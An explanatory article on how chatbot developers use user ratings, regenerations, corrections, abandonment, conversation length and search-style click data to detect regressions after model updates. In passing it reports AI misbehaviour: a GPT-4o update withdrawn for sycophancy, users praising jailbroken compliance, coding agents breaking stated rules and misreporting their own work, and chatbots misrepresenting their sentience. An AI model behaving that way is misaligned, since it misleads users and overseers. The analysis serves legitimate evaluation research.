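# User ratings and behavior as signals that a chatbot update made answers worse

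## What does a chatbot record about its users' reactions, and what counts as a regression?

Companies often change their chatbots, sometimes every few weeks, and any change can make the answers better or worse. To find out which, they rely partly on their users. They count presses of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer and record what people do next, such as asking for another answer, leaving, or coming back the following day.

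On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model that serves ChatGPT's free plan, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own safety document, the updated model made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six measures. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, the average answer shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, and the score, adjusted for length, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. On a harder variant, the score fell from 27.2 to 22.8.

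OpenAI has a scoring scheme for answers to health questions, and the new version scored lower. Most of what people ask a free chatbot has no answer key, such as how to word a letter to a landlord, whether a business plan makes sense, or what to say to a sister. Someone who found the old version long-winded and gushing may be better off with the new one even if it makes slightly more mistakes, but OpenAI can't look up whether that is true. Outsiders know even less, because OpenAI's announcement gave no comparative figures on flattery.

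### Regressions

A regression is a drop in the quality or safety of a product's answers caused by the developer's own change to the model, its instructions or the software around it. The term comes from software testing, where it means that something that worked before a change fails after it. Regressions are less clear-cut in chatbots because quality has many aspects and an update can be compared with more than one earlier version. For example, the October update made Luna less accurate than the October 7 version, but Luna's error rates were still lower than those of GPT-5.6 Luna, the free plan's model in August.

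The clause about the developer's own change matters too, because satisfaction can fall while the answers stay the same, if people start asking harder questions or come to expect more. In *UXBench*, a test that researchers at Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University built from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that users' expectations rise as models improve. If they are right, ratings could slowly fall without any change having made the answers worse.

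A drop in answer quality counts as a regression whether or not the company intended the change that caused it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on January 10, 2026, the company reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning in the Standard and Light settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update accidentally lowered the Extended setting, which OpenAI restored on February 4. If the shorter reasoning produced worse answers, both cuts were regressions in answer quality. The deliberate cut is harder to judge because users got faster responses, and their preference for speed does not show how much accuracy they would knowingly give up for it.

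### How a developer makes an update and checks it

A new version usually starts from a base model that has learned language from a very large body of text. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the two stages of training that follow. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of ideal responses that people or earlier models wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, each response gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

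Such a score is a reward signal, and OpenAI uses several at once. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. The weights matter as much as the signals. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that answer A scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for user liking, while answer B scores 0.6 and 0.9. The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted sum:

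total reward = (weight on correctness × correctness) + (weight on liking × liking)

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A gets 0.80 and B gets 0.66, so training favors A. If the weights are made equal while the answers and people's opinions of them stay the same, A gets 0.65 and B gets 0.75, so training favors B.

Developers have to interpret a user's click before they can train a chatbot on it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The interface takes a measurement, such as a button press. The developer translates it into a form that can update a reward model, which is trained to predict the score an answer would receive. The chatbot then trains against the reward model's predictions. Along the way, someone has to decide how to count unrated answers and how many thumbs-up offset one thumbs-down.

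Some updates don't change the model. A developer can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, as OpenAI did on January 22, 2026, to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. It can also change the product. The title of TechRadar's *Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone* quotes a subscriber's reaction to a trial merger of ChatGPT's chat and work modes, which OpenAI gave first to a small group of paying users. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI adjusted the style of GPT-5.5 Instant and on the same day removed canvas, a feature for writing and coding, from that model, so a user who grew unhappy that week might have been reacting to either change.

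Developers first check a new model through offline evaluation, running it on a fixed set of prompts and scoring the answers before any user sees them. HealthBench is one such set, and others at OpenAI cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Some draw on real conversations. In its safety report on an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI described a set built around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and cautioned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a set is good for comparing two models on hard cases, but it can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user encounters an error.

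Staff who know the intended behavior well also talk to the candidate model, which people at OpenAI call "vibe checks", and separate safety evaluations can block a launch. OpenAI then tries the model on a small share of its users in an online controlled experiment, or A/B test. It randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares what they do, looking at thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Well-run experiments also track guardrail metrics, which must not get worse while the target metric improves.

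Random assignment helps separate the effect of a new version from the effects of other changes made at the same time. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an August update that gave free users both GPT-5.6 Luna as their default model and unlimited text chats. If free users sent more messages in September than in July, that could be because they liked the new model or because they no longer had a message limit. In an A/B test, both groups have the same limits in the same week, so a difference between them comes from the version or from chance.

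Monitoring continues once everyone has the update, though by then there may be no group left on the old version to compare with. It uses ratings, complaints and usage, as well as automated tools that don't depend on users' reactions. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated tools had detected more content flags. The company had only meant to improve the length of the responses. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* describes similar monitors that look for possible factual problems in live health answers.

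Developers therefore use user signals at several stages. The signals can serve as a reward during training, as thumbs ratings did in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew within days for sycophancy (telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests). They provide much of the evidence in the A/B test and in later monitoring. They can also help developers choose prompts for the next offline evaluation. Hong and colleagues built their main test of response quality entirely from exchanges in which a user had disliked the original answer.

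### Explicit feedback, implicit feedback and the events behind them

Telemetry is the automatic record of how people use a product, including which buttons they press, when they send a message and when they stop. It gives developers two kinds of evidence about answer quality. Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a heart reaction or a written report. Implicit feedback is behavior from which the developer infers a judgment, such as regenerating (asking for another answer to the same prompt), rephrasing, leaving, continuing or keeping the text.

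Researchers disagree about whether a complaint typed into the chat is explicit or implicit feedback. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), a study of simulated chatbot users, counts a message like "you made a calculation mistake" as explicit negative feedback. Hong and colleagues classify such complaints as implicit. Treating them as implicit seems more practical, since the user is mainly trying to get a better answer and the company needs software to find the criticism among millions of ordinary messages.

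| Signal | Kind | Event the software logs | Usual denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, thumbs-down, heart | Explicit | Button press attached to one answer | Answer, or rated answer |
| Written report | Explicit | Text or category sent through a form | Answer, or user |
| Side-by-side choice | Explicit | Which of two answers the user picks | Comparison shown |
| Regeneration | Implicit | Retry button, or a message asking for the answer again | Answer |
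| Rephrasing | Implicit | New message that closely resembles the last one | Answer |
| Complaint in the chat | Implicit | Message that software classes as dissatisfied | Answer that drew a reply |
| Keeping the text | Implicit | Copy command or accepted suggestion | Answer |
| Abandonment | Implicit | No further action within a set time | Conversation |
| Conversation length | Implicit | Number of messages the user sends | Conversation |
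| Return visit | Implicit | New request in a later period | User active in the earlier period |

Even a thumb rating, the simplest event in the table, needs some interpretation. In many interfaces, a second click on a filled thumb empties it, and *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) found that products often do not explain whether this withdraws the rating. Most participants in that study did not expect a second click on the same thumb to do anything. Some products also give no sign that they have received the rating, so users may click again. A log of raw clicks and a log of final ratings can therefore give different totals for the same period, and a redesign of the button can change both totals without any change to the model.

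Explicit ratings are also rare. In 40,000 sampled sessions, Hong and colleagues found 65 dislikes, about one for every 600 sessions, and 4,773 cases of a user rephrasing a question. Rephrasings are much harder to interpret, because the problem was sometimes the answer and sometimes the user's original question.

### Counting per answer, per rating or per conversation

A count of thumbs-down means little without a denominator, and the choice of denominator can change which version looks worse. In an invented A/B test, for example, each version gives 100,000 answers.

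| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 600 | 300 |
| Thumbs-down | 400 | 300 |
| Thumbs-down per answer | 0.40% | 0.30% |
| Thumbs-down per rated answer | 40% | 50% |

Measured per answer, the new version draws a quarter fewer complaints. Measured per rated answer, its disapproval has risen from 40% to 50%. Both figures are correct, and a simple identity connects them:

thumbs-down per answer = (share of answers that users rate) × (thumbs-down per rated answer)

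The share of answers that users rated fell from 1% to 0.6%. This was a bigger proportional change than the rise in disapproval among rated answers, so the share of all answers that users rated negatively fell. The table doesn't show why users rated fewer answers. Perhaps the new answers were duller and pleased users stopped bothering to rate them, or perhaps the new layout made the buttons harder to find. A developer who sees only one of the two disapproval percentages won't know to ask why, so the rating rate should be reported alongside them.

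The rating rate also depends on whether it is counted per message or per conversation. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) covers nine weeks of telemetry from a coding assistant that Google's own engineers use. The 372 sampled users had about 6,300 conversations, with about 36,000 messages. They rated roughly 200 answers, which is 0.6% of messages, but those ratings fell in about 120 conversations, or 2% of conversations. Ratings therefore look more than three times as common per conversation as per message. An update that makes conversations longer will tend to raise thumbs-down per conversation even when each answer is as good as before, because every conversation contains more answers to dislike.

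These measures also leave some users out. Nam and colleagues included only people who had made more than ten requests, to exclude those who were just trying the tool, so their 0.6% describes fairly regular users. Tone can be measured only when a user replies to an answer. A third of the conversations consisted of a single message, so this measure misses people who left after one answer, whether they were satisfied or fed up.

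### What test sets leave out

Developers want these signals, though they are sparse and hard to interpret, mainly because they cover tasks that tests miss. A test set contains only the tasks somebody thought to include, while a product's hundreds of millions of users bring nearly everything else. Use also changes faster than tests do. OpenAI said in May 2025 that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Some faults are also hard to test for. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to improve tone, relevance and conversational flow, it described these as problems that "don't always show up in benchmarks" and said the changes reflected user feedback.

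Developers can also have another AI model grade answers instead of relying on user feedback. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on 1,000 answers that had drawn positive feedback and 1,000 that had drawn negative feedback. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, matched the users' verdict 75.3% of the time but recognized only 61.5% of the answers that users had disliked. All 26 leaned toward approval. The comparison measures agreement with users, not correctness, but it suggests that off-the-shelf AI judges miss much of what annoys people.

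However, the faults that annoy users may not be the ones that harm them. Verbosity was the most common fault in the disliked answers in the UXBench data, and UXBench describes the negative cases as mostly problems of experience, such as weak engagement or emotional insensitivity, rather than factual errors. Nam and colleagues note that a user can be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong. These findings come from logs of a Chinese assistant and a Google coding tool, so they may not apply exactly to ChatGPT. If they do, user signals would reflect the October Luna update's shorter answers sooner than its extra mistakes.

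## What can ratings, regenerations, abandonment and conversation length reveal?

People who use Adobe Express, a design app, can search a gallery of templates or ask an AI assistant to make a design. In August 2026, chat users reworded their requests more often than gallery users did (44.4% against 33.1%). In *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently*, Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku (2026) attribute the higher rate to people refining designs rather than to worse results. Someone who types a second gallery search probably didn't like the first results, whereas someone who writes to the chat again usually has a design on the screen and wants to change it, with a request like "make it bluer." They didn't ask users about this, but inferred it because most chat requests never trigger a template search.

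Nearly every signal in a chatbot's telemetry has two possible interpretations like these. Each signal also responds to only some faults, so a developer needs to know which kinds of regression it can reveal.

### Thumbs ratings

If thumbs-down ratings rise after an update, the simplest explanation is that people like the new answers less, but the rise could also come from a change in who is rating. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of how useful generative AI is to different occupations, used thumbs ratings from Microsoft's Copilot. Because people who do some kinds of task may be more critical than people who do others, the study also used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each conversation had completed the user's task.

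In a hypothetical example, programmers give a thumbs-down to 3 in every 1,000 answers and everyone else to 1 in 1,000. If programmers grow from 20% to 40% of the traffic, the overall rate rises from 1.4 to 1.8 per 1,000, although nobody's opinion of the answers has changed. A chart of ratings over time has this problem, which an A/B test avoids.

A better feedback form can change how much feedback people give, just as a redesigned button can. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, built a chat interface with six aids for giving feedback and had 20 people use both it and ordinary ChatGPT. With the aids, people gave more frequent and more useful feedback.

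Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are best at catching faults that users notice while reading and find annoying enough to rate, such as a needless refusal or a reply in the wrong language. They are poor at catching errors that users can't check. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users about what stops them from giving good feedback and identified verifiability as one of four barriers.

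### Regeneration

A user may regenerate an answer because it was bad, or because they want a second poem to compare with the first. A request for more can also be ambiguous. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a paper about training chatbots on users' follow-up messages, includes an example in which a user asks for 20 themes for a children's summer camp, then for 20 more that are creative, and then simply for 20 more. The paper classes the last message as a re-attempt without feedback, but the user may have found the second list dull or liked it enough to want a longer one.

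The coding scheme in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* has separate tags for asking the chatbot to redo an unsatisfactory output, to continue one that seems incomplete, and to clarify. A jump in requests to continue would suggest that the new version stops too early, a specific fault that is probably easy to fix. A company that counted all three kinds of request together wouldn't see it.

The regeneration rate should be most sensitive to intermittent faults, because a second attempt can fix them. If a new version refuses a certain request every time, users will learn that regenerating doesn't help, and the rate may fall back to normal while the fault remains.

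### Rephrasing, correction and praise in the next message

A user's next message is usually more informative than a click because it often contains the reason for their reaction. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts these reactions into five categories. One of the researchers then read 300 multi-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 different models. After discarding non-English and offensive conversations, they had 223 left. Of these, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all.

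| Category | What the user does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Makes the same request again, often in other words | 37 |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included, or doubts it ("Was it like that?") | 24 |
| Point out an error, with a correction | Explains what was wrong or how to fix it ("No, I wanted...") | 18 |
| Point out an error, without a correction | Only reports that the answer was wrong ("That's incorrect") | 13 |
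| Praise | Thanks or compliments the chatbot | 9 |

Only 9 of the 101 cases were praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain that correcting a chatbot may get the user a better answer, while thanking it brings no practical benefit. A user who says nothing after an answer may therefore be completely satisfied, and thank-yous give developers little data on quality.

The categories also differ in how much a developer can learn from them about a regression. A correction with an explanation identifies a particular fault, such as a constraint the model missed. Rephrasing is more ambiguous because the user asks again without mentioning the answer. Requests for clarification are the weakest evidence, since they often mean the answer was on the right track but incomplete.

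These signals are easiest to interpret when the user has one definite goal. In a game from *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), a person described abstract shapes and a model had to select the right ones from a set of ten. The same model then classified the person's follow-up messages from past games as positive or negative, and the researchers retrained it on the moves that had drawn a positive reaction. Over six rounds of play and retraining, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%. Ordinary chats are harder to interpret because users change the subject, change their minds and think of new requests.

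Estimates of how common such feedback is vary widely. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found it in roughly 30% of conversations, while Sharma and colleagues cite WildFeedback, another dataset, in which just under 4% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contained any. Much of the gap may come from how researchers count. The 30% figure covers only conversations in which the user wrote at least twice, and so had a chance to react, and it includes every rephrasing and request for clarification.

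### How reliably people and software recognize the feedback

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled every user message after the first in 75 conversations from the LMSYS logs and 34 from the WildChat logs, using the categories in the table plus "no feedback". LMSYS contributors were mostly testing models against each other, whereas WildChat users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations, and used them for everyday tasks.

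Over half of the later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. In the LMSYS conversations, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of the 25 messages from the fifth onward. In WildChat, the figures were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86. These rates are not reliable estimates of how often ordinary chatbot users are unhappy, because Liu and colleagues reused LMSYS conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. They chose the WildChat conversations at random, but 34 is a small sample. Users still writing after five messages are also likely to be revising something.

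People don't fully agree on what counts as feedback. Two of the researchers independently labeled about 54 of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 for the exact category. Because agreement on the exact category was lower, a small change in the rate of clarification requests, for example, could come from how the labelers read borderline messages.

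Software did much worse. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations, with a prompt that included worked examples, and asked it to label each message. It found 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained it. Its accuracy at telling feedback from no feedback was 41.6%, lower than if it had labeled every message in this sample as feedback. Its accuracy across all six labels was higher, at 49.0%. Merging labels can't make the same set of predictions less accurate, so the two figures probably come from separate runs.

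GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones may do better. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to find moments in coding sessions when a developer objected to something the AI had done. GPT-5.4 flagged 29,896 possible cases, then rejected nearly half of them in a second pass. One recurring mistake was flagging behavior that the model considered bad practice but the developer hadn't complained about. Human experts judged 93% of a sample of the remaining cases to be genuine.

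A detector with a steady error rate can still be useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot, since it will miss about the same share of complaints for each. But an update may change the detector's error rate. If the new version ends each answer with a question, users will reply to those questions, and the detector may misclassify the replies as clarification requests.

### Praise for the wrong answers

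Liu and colleagues also scored samples of 1,000 user messages with Perspective API, which rates how toxic a text is. In both collections, messages whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Reading examples, they found that users tended to praise the model when it did not refuse an inappropriate request. Many of the praised exchanges in LMSYS were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, in which the user encouraged the model to go further.

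An update that made a chatbot easier to jailbreak could therefore increase praise, at least on a site like LMSYS. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were on average the best written, and Liu and colleagues suggest that those users were praising good answers to difficult questions. Refusals explained little of the negative feedback in either collection, because they made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before complaints as before praise.

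### Whether the feedback improves a model

Liu and colleagues then used several methods to train two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the feedback. One method, KTO, reinforced answers that users had praised and discouraged answers they had criticized. The others used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers to prompts whose original answers users had criticized, with or without seeing the user's complaint. GPT-4 then graded the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which contains longer and harder requests from real users. The results were mixed, and those for Vicuna-7B trained on WildChat data were typical.

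| What Vicuna-7B trained on | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Praised and criticized answers (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.29 |
| New answers, written without the complaint | 6.38 | 27.97 |
| New answers, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.38 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint produced the best score on the short questions and the worst on the hard ones in WildBench. Mistral-7B started much lower and gained from every method, but it also scored higher on WildBench without the complaints (51.66) than with them (31.80). Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the instructions closely.

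Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) that the feedback was useful and the automated judges had missed its value. They introduced errors into good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, and asked models to repair them. A small model fixed 42.7% of the errors without feedback and 77.9% with feedback that described the error. In a similar test on real conversations, feedback raised the figure from 26% to 53%. When only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred it in just 54% of the small model's cases from real conversations and 34% of a larger model's.

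The experiment with planted errors is convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong. In the real conversations, a revision counted as "fixed" if it addressed the complaint, and only one of the two versions had seen the complaint, which gave it an advantage. People and the AI grader also agreed poorly on these conversations, with a kappa of 0.24. In the new work, an AI filter judged that only 47.9% of the complaints contained a lesson that applies to everyone who asks the same question. Others were personal, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. Complaints of that kind would appear at the same rate however good the model was.

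### Corrections and interruptions in coding assistants

The best recent measurements of friction come from coding assistants, because some developers publish their sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had opted to log them publicly, most of them with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure, and they interrupted it in 4.5% of turns. Yet an AI judge gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of 50 or more out of 100. The rates may not apply beyond these early adopters working on public code, but among them pushing back is a normal part of getting a job done.

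The correction rate is more informative when the tasks stay the same. *SWE-Together* (2026) turned real coding sessions into repeatable tasks and had different agents attempt them for a simulated user. Agents that needed more correction did markedly worse on the tasks. The simulated user can't interrupt or edit files, so the test leaves out part of what real programmers do. Still, it suggests that a rise in corrections between two versions on the same mix of tasks is worth taking seriously, even though one version's rate is not very informative by itself.

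Whether a message counts as a correction depends partly on the definition. "Why did you delete that test?" could be a complaint or curiosity. Under the classification instructions in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), another project that simulates users of coding agents, a question counts as a correction if it casts doubt on a choice the agent made, and tone alone is not enough to decide.

Corrections are good at revealing when the agent ignored or misunderstood instructions. Of the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues kept, 38% involved breaking a rule the developer had stated, 27% involved misreading what the developer wanted, and 23% involved the agent misreporting its own work. Some episodes fell into more than one group. Their method can't detect cases where a developer rewrites the code without saying anything.

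Users usually stop an answer midway because they can see it's going wrong or because it's taking too long. Experienced users can also interrupt more often than new ones. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupted about 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. New users more often approve each action, so they can decline a bad step without interrupting, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when needed. Interruptions could therefore rise as a product's users gain experience, even if the model hasn't changed.

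Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, a vendor's summary of the same research, lists the reasons people gave for interrupting. The most common was to add missing technical context (32%), while 17% interrupted because the agent seemed stuck or slow, and 7% because they already had enough help to carry on alone. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports similarly varied reasons among people who used AI agents to operate websites. Some stepped in because the agent was repeating itself, and others to add a preference they hadn't thought to mention, such as a brand of toothpaste.

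Users should interrupt answers more often after an update that makes them slower or more long-winded. Interruptions won't reveal errors in short answers, which finish before anyone can stop them. Users may interrupt a faster model less often even if it's less accurate, because they have less time to press the stop button.

### Copying and keeping the text

If people copy fewer answers or delete more of what the assistant wrote, the answers may have become less useful. But many good answers don't need to be copied, such as the boiling point of ethanol or advice about a quarrel. A user may also copy a bad answer to show a colleague or to ask another chatbot what is wrong with it. The results also depend heavily on which actions are counted. At Adobe, the share of chat sessions with a meaningful action was 7.6% under one definition and 40.5% under another.

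Code offers a firmer measure, because programmers keep particular lines when they save a finished change. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, 59.4% of the code the agent wrote ended up in a saved change. The figure was 65.0% where the agent wrote virtually all the saved code. They point out that the higher rate could mean better code or less careful users. The second explanation has some support, because these changes introduced 0.47 potential security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the saved code themselves. Retention, which GitHub also tracks for Copilot, should therefore reveal code that plainly fails or isn't what the programmer wanted, but not flaws that nobody looks for.

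### Abandonment

A user who leaves right after an answer may have given up or may have got what they came for. Search researchers call the second case good abandonment. Adobe's chat had a recorded abandonment rate of 59.5%, but that figure was inflated. When users left the chat and then exported their design, the system logged the export in a new session and counted the chat as abandoned.

Counting only logged sessions can overstate success. An AI judge gave the sessions in SWE-chat an average success score of 73.2 out of 100, but the logs may lack sessions that people abandoned early. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if these missing sessions made up 10% of the total and each scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9. At 30%, it would fall to 51.2.

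Abandonment is most likely to reveal a sudden technical fault, such as answers that take a minute to appear or stop after one line, because many people will leave at the same point. It's nearly useless for detecting wrong answers that are stated confidently, because a user who believes a wrong answer leaves just as a satisfied user does.

### Conversation length

Longer conversations can accompany either improvement or decline, as two invented examples illustrate.

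A student asks a chatbot to solve 3x + 5 = 20. The old version gives the answer with its working, the student says thanks, and the conversation ends after two messages from the student. The new version asks what to do with the 5. The student suggests subtracting it, works out that x is 5, asks to try another equation, says how to start on 2x − 7 = 9, and gets x = 8. The student sends six messages and learns to solve a similar equation without help.

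An office worker asks for a spreadsheet formula that adds up March sales. The old version gives one that works, and the worker says thanks, again sending two messages in total. The new version uses a function that doesn't exist in the worker's older copy of Excel. The worker reports an error, reports it again after the next attempt, explains that the program is Excel 2016, says it still doesn't work and finally writes "forget it." The worker has also sent six messages in this case.

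The conversation became three times as long in both cases, so a chart of average length would look the same. But each of the student's messages moves on to a new step and none corrects the tutor, while four of the worker's six messages deal with the same failure. A developer could tell the cases apart by reporting length alongside the share of messages that repeat or correct something, though only as accurately as software can recognize such messages.

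Conversations can also run long for reasons that have little to do with getting something done. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined logs from heavy chatbot users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few months. It estimated how many more messages followed each type of message, adjusting for its position in the conversation. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, conversations lasted more than twice as long on average. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, they lasted over 50% longer. The romance may not have caused the extra messages, since people inclined to talk for hours may also be inclined toward romance. But a company that treated length as a sign of quality would score those conversations highly, and would reinforce them if it trained on length.

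Some regressions change conversation length. If a new version leaves out information that people need, they have to ask for it, and conversations get longer. If the new version starts refusing ordinary requests, many conversations will end sooner.

### Switching models and coming back

Some chatbots let people choose among several models. If many users go back to the previous one soon after an update, that's fairly strong evidence of a problem, because they have tried both and bothered to change a setting. They may also be avoiding a usage limit, looking for a faster reply or undoing a change of default they never asked for. People who switch tend to know the menu well, so their choices are weak evidence about casual users or anyone whose plan offers a single model. Switching rates are good for detecting a change of style that regular users dislike. They can also reveal a fault in one specialty,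 such as legal drafting, if the developer breaks them down by task.

A fall in return visits could reflect accumulated disappointment, but school holidays, a price rise, a rival's launch or the end of a project would also reduce them. By the time the fall is clear, the developer may have released another update. A serious decline in quality across many tasks should eventually reduce return visits, but a fault that affects one question in fifty will go unnoticed, and the data don't show which answer drove someone away. People also keep using a product that has become worse if their employer pays for it or if it holds years of their conversations.

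## What did web search learn from clicks and their absence?

Search engine companies were short of ratings long before chatbots existed. Fox, Karnawat and colleagues (2005) note in *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* that collecting explicit feedback from searchers can take a lot of time and change how people search. Companies can pay judges to rate the results, but a judge who sees only the words "michael jordan" has to guess whether the searcher wanted the basketball player or the statistician. Clicks are plentiful and easy to collect, and they come from the searchers themselves, who know what they were looking for.

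Search researchers found that a click on a page isn't always an endorsement of it, although some early systems that learned from clicks treated every click as one. Much of what the researchers worked out afterwards also applies to chatbots.

### Where people look and where they click

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues asked Cornell undergraduates to use Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, and tracked their eye movements. Other people then judged how relevant the search results were. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often, but clicked the first far more. They paid much less attention to results below the sixth, which they usually had to scroll to see.

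The first result may have been better, so in a second phase some students saw Google's top two results in swapped order. None of them suspected anything. When the judges preferred the result now at the top, students clicked only that one on 15 results pages and only the one below it on 1. When the judges preferred the lower result, students still clicked only the top one on 10 pages and only the lower one on 7.

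These numbers are small, but Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) report in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* that the effect was statistically significant with both Google's order and the swapped one. This tendency to click higher results regardless of relevance is called position bias. Part of it comes from people not seeing the lower results. Joachims and colleagues conjecture that the rest comes from trust in the search engine, which leads people to click the top result even after looking at a better one.

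Clicks also depend on the quality of the other results. A third group of students saw Google's results in reverse order. They clicked less often (0.64 times per query, compared with 0.80 in the normal order), and the results they clicked were less relevant on average, because they had worse results to choose from. So a click mostly shows that a result looked better than the others the person had noticed.

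### Using clicks as comparisons

The 2005 study therefore treated clicks as comparisons between results. If someone clicks the third result and skips the second, the third probably looked better to them, since people mostly read down the list. Students who clicked the third result had first looked at the second 83% of the time. The preferences inferred this way matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, not far below the 89.5% agreement between two judges. The method worked about as well on the swapped and reversed results.

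Another rule assumed that a clicked result was better than the unclicked one directly below it. With Google's normal order, this matched the judges 84.1% of the time, which looks even better. But Google usually puts the better result higher, so the rule would have matched them 62.4% of the time even if people had always clicked the first result without judging it. On the reversed results, the rule's accuracy fell to 70.0%, which shows that a signal can look more accurate than it is when it mostly confirms what the system already does.

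Comparing a clicked result with the skipped results above it can only favor a lower result over a higher one. A system that learns only from these comparisons therefore tends to reverse its own ranking, as Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) explain in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*.

Comparisons carry over well from search to chatbots when the user has seen both options. The clearest case is a choice between two answers shown side by side. The developer should randomize their order, since a trust effect like the one in search could favor either position. A user who regenerates an answer and then copies the second version has also made a comparison, though a less controlled one. In both cases, the user may have picked the less bad of two poor answers. If an update makes every answer worse, comparing two answers from the new version won't reveal it, so one has to come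 from the old version.

### The examination model and its correction

Comparisons throw away some information, because they don't estimate how relevant each result is. The examination model does. In its simplest form, a person clicks a result if they look at it and find it relevant:

P(click) = P(examined at that rank) × P(relevant)

P(relevant) is the chance that someone who looks at a result wants it. Suppose 1,000 people make the same search. Everyone looks at the first result, half look at the second, a third at the third and a quarter at the fourth. The figures below are invented.

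| Page | Rank | P(examined) | P(relevant) | Clicks | Clicks ÷ P(examined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 300 | 300 |
| B | 2 | 1/2 | 0.40 | 200 | 400 |
| C | 3 | 1/3 | 0.24 | 80 | 240 |
| D | 4 | 1/4 | 0.60 | 150 | 600 |

Page A gets twice as many clicks as page D, although people who see D are twice as likely to want it. Dividing each page's clicks by the chance that people looked at it fixes this, and D moves to the top. The method is called inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability of examination. A click at rank 4 counts four times because, for every person who looked that far down, three others didn't. The examination probability cancels out:

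expected weighted clicks = searches × P(examined) × P(relevant) ÷ P(examined) = searches × P(relevant)

The search engine doesn't need to determine why people didn't click a page, and it usually can't distinguish people who rejected the page from those who never saw it.

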